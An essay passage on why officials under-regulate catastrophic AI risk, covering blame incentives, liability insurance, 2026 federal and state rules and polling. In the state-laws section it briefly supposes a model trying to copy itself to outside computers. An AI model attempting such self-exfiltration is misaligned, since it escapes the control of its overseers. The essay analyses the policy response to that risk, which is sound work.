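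These results don't contradict the voting data, because surveys describe a choice that people might never have noticed in an election. Together, the two studies suggest that politicians could win credit for prevention if they publicized it. That is easier for a flood wall, which voters can see, than for a decision to block the release of an AI model. The official would have to persuade people that the model was dangerous while the company that built it argued that it was not.

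### Too much regulation of the wrong risks

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) applies this kind of argument directly to AI in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. (He is not the Alex Tabarrok who wrote of the FDA's invisible graveyard.) He separates misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests on their own. He expects governments to regulate misuse as they regulate other technologies, with some reasonable rules and many costly ones that come from omission bias and pressure from organized groups, but to neglect misalignment, because most of the people it would harm live in other countries or in the future and can't vote in the next election.

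Nuclear technology is his main precedent. Governments cracked down on civilian nuclear power while racing one another to build nuclear weapons. They acted like the official in the table, who is too strict about a reactor accident and too lax about a war that could kill billions. But leaders built the weapons mainly because they feared their enemies, and many believed the weapons would prevent a war, so blame explains only part of the contrast.

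Tabarrok also doubts that politicians understand warnings about extinction as they are meant. At the 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant "the effect on jobs."

Readers of the essay raised several objections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that people who want regulation to prevent extinction already know it often goes wrong, but think the outcome would be worse without it. He favored narrow rules, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their most advanced internal systems can do. Richard Ngo worried that rules strict enough to prevent extinction could lead to totalitarian government. Seth Herd pointed out that officials have children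 and grandchildren, so selfish officials might change their minds once they understood the danger. This is the strongest answer to the capped-blame argument, because even a small personal stake greatly reduced the official's mistake in the example.

Another reader, cousin_it, asked why anyone should trust companies instead, if they care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies can be more farsighted than politicians. A farmer about to retire still looks after the soil because exhausted land would sell for less, but a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell.

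This is right about losses that reduce a company's value, but it does not cover losses greater than that value. A company's losses are limited, as an official's blame is, so a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that even if its model does $10 trillion of damage. Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it causes, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence that being judgment-proof makes companies less careful about environmental damage.

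For companies, compulsory insurance is a partial remedy. If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage, a fair premium would be at least $100 million a year. The company would pay this even if nothing went wrong, and could reduce it by making the model safer. Insurance can't cover extinction, since no insurer would survive to pay. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* therefore suggests punitive damages for smaller accidents, particularly when the precautions that would have prevented them would also make a catastrophe less likely. Punitive damages for other accidents might lead a company to prevent those without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

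Events in 2026 only partly fit Tabarrok's prediction. The government restricted Fable and GPT-5.6 in June over concerns about misuse by hackers, and no official is known to have restricted a model for fear that it would escape human control. But a fair regulator might have made the same choice, because testers had already shown that models could find and exploit software flaws. Tabarrok's claim that no government would consider regulating misalignment is out of date. By the fall, the White House had an accord with AI companies on superintelligence, and the president was arguing in public about whether AI could destroy humanity.

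### Pressure on officials in the fall of 2026

President Trump's position shifted within two months. On September 14 he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he accepted "guardrails" as long as they did not put the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

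An official who works for this president would have trouble guessing which error would hurt their career more. Concern about China makes restriction errors more visible, because critics can point to a rival's progress. If that concern raised the official's chance of blame for a restriction error from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold in the example would rise from 2.7% to 12%. The new threshold would be closer to the correct 20% for a harm of 100, but almost 5,000 times too high for a harm of 1,000,000.

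Some of the pressure on regulators to keep pace with other countries is reasonable. If a Chinese company will release an equally dangerous model in two months, holding back an American one prevents only two months of risk, and a fair regulator would take that into account. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the race itself, because each country can then use the other to justify taking the same risk.

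Companies also lobby for the rules they prefer. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was too imprecise. Safety advocates considered the proposal weaker than the main bill before Congress.

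A court hearing would protect companies from unexplained orders like the one that shut down Fable, and it would prevent officials from blocking models over moderate harms, where fear of blame makes them too strict. It would work less well for the largest harms. Suppose judges took "imminent catastrophic risk" to mean at least a 10% chance of disaster. In the example, that threshold would be right for a harm of 225 but 4,000 times too high for a harm of 1,000,000. An official who already had little to gain from stopping a 1% risk of catastrophe would also be almost certain to lose in court. Judges could read the phrase less strictly, but "imminent" fits poorly with dangers that nobody can demonstrate until they happen.

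### State laws without a license

State legislatures have gone further than Congress, but they have not required companies to get permission to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes both laws.

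New York's fines are small. The state can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025). That version also required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but let companies choose the safeguards.

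Salib, a law professor who is skeptical of most AI regulation, supported the bill and criticized writers who wanted rules against AI catastrophes but opposed each one that lawmakers proposed. Their objections, such as that the terms were vague and the enforcers overworked, would apply to almost any law. Salib expected no federal action soon, since Vice President Vance had said in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." The restrictions of June 2026 proved him wrong about hacking, though they came from executive orders and export controls, not a new safety law.

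These laws create no license, so no state official has to sign an approval and fear being blamed for it. That avoids the over-caution that critics of the FDA describe, but it also means that nobody has the specific job of stopping a release. The laws could still affect blame by creating a record. If a company reports that a model tried to copy itself to outside computers, and a disaster of the same kind follows a year later, investigators can ask who read the report. Officials would then have a reason to act on warnings, at least when smaller incidents come before the disaster and people survive to investigate it.

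### What the public says it wants

Wiener's theory implies that the public should care less than experts about an AI catastrophe, but recent polls suggest that Americans care a good deal. In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast," 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow." Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

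There is less evidence about safety testing before release. According to a passage that the AI Now Institute reprints, 52% of respondents in a January 2022 poll supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. The question did not concern frontier models, and the poll predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed a lot since then.

None of these answers shows that voters would reward an official for blocking a particular model. Rating a goal as important requires no sacrifice, and people can want slower development in general while objecting when a tool they use disappears. They may also be worried about dangers other than catastrophe. About as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, and a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed was most worried about losing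 his job to self-driving trucks. A politician could respond to that fear with employment rules that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Still, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, although no AI catastrophe had happened. In the capped-blame example, the official is blamed for a release only after harm occurs. If voters also punished officials for taking a known risk, a small amount of blame could change the decision. The official in the example released a model with a 1% chance of doing harm of 1,000,000 because expected blame was 0.9 for releasing it and 2.5 for blocking it. If the release itself brought an additional blame of 2, whatever happened afterwards, the expected blame for releasing the model would rise to 2.9, and the official would block it.

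For that to work, voters would need to know about the risk and have someone else to vote for. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI.
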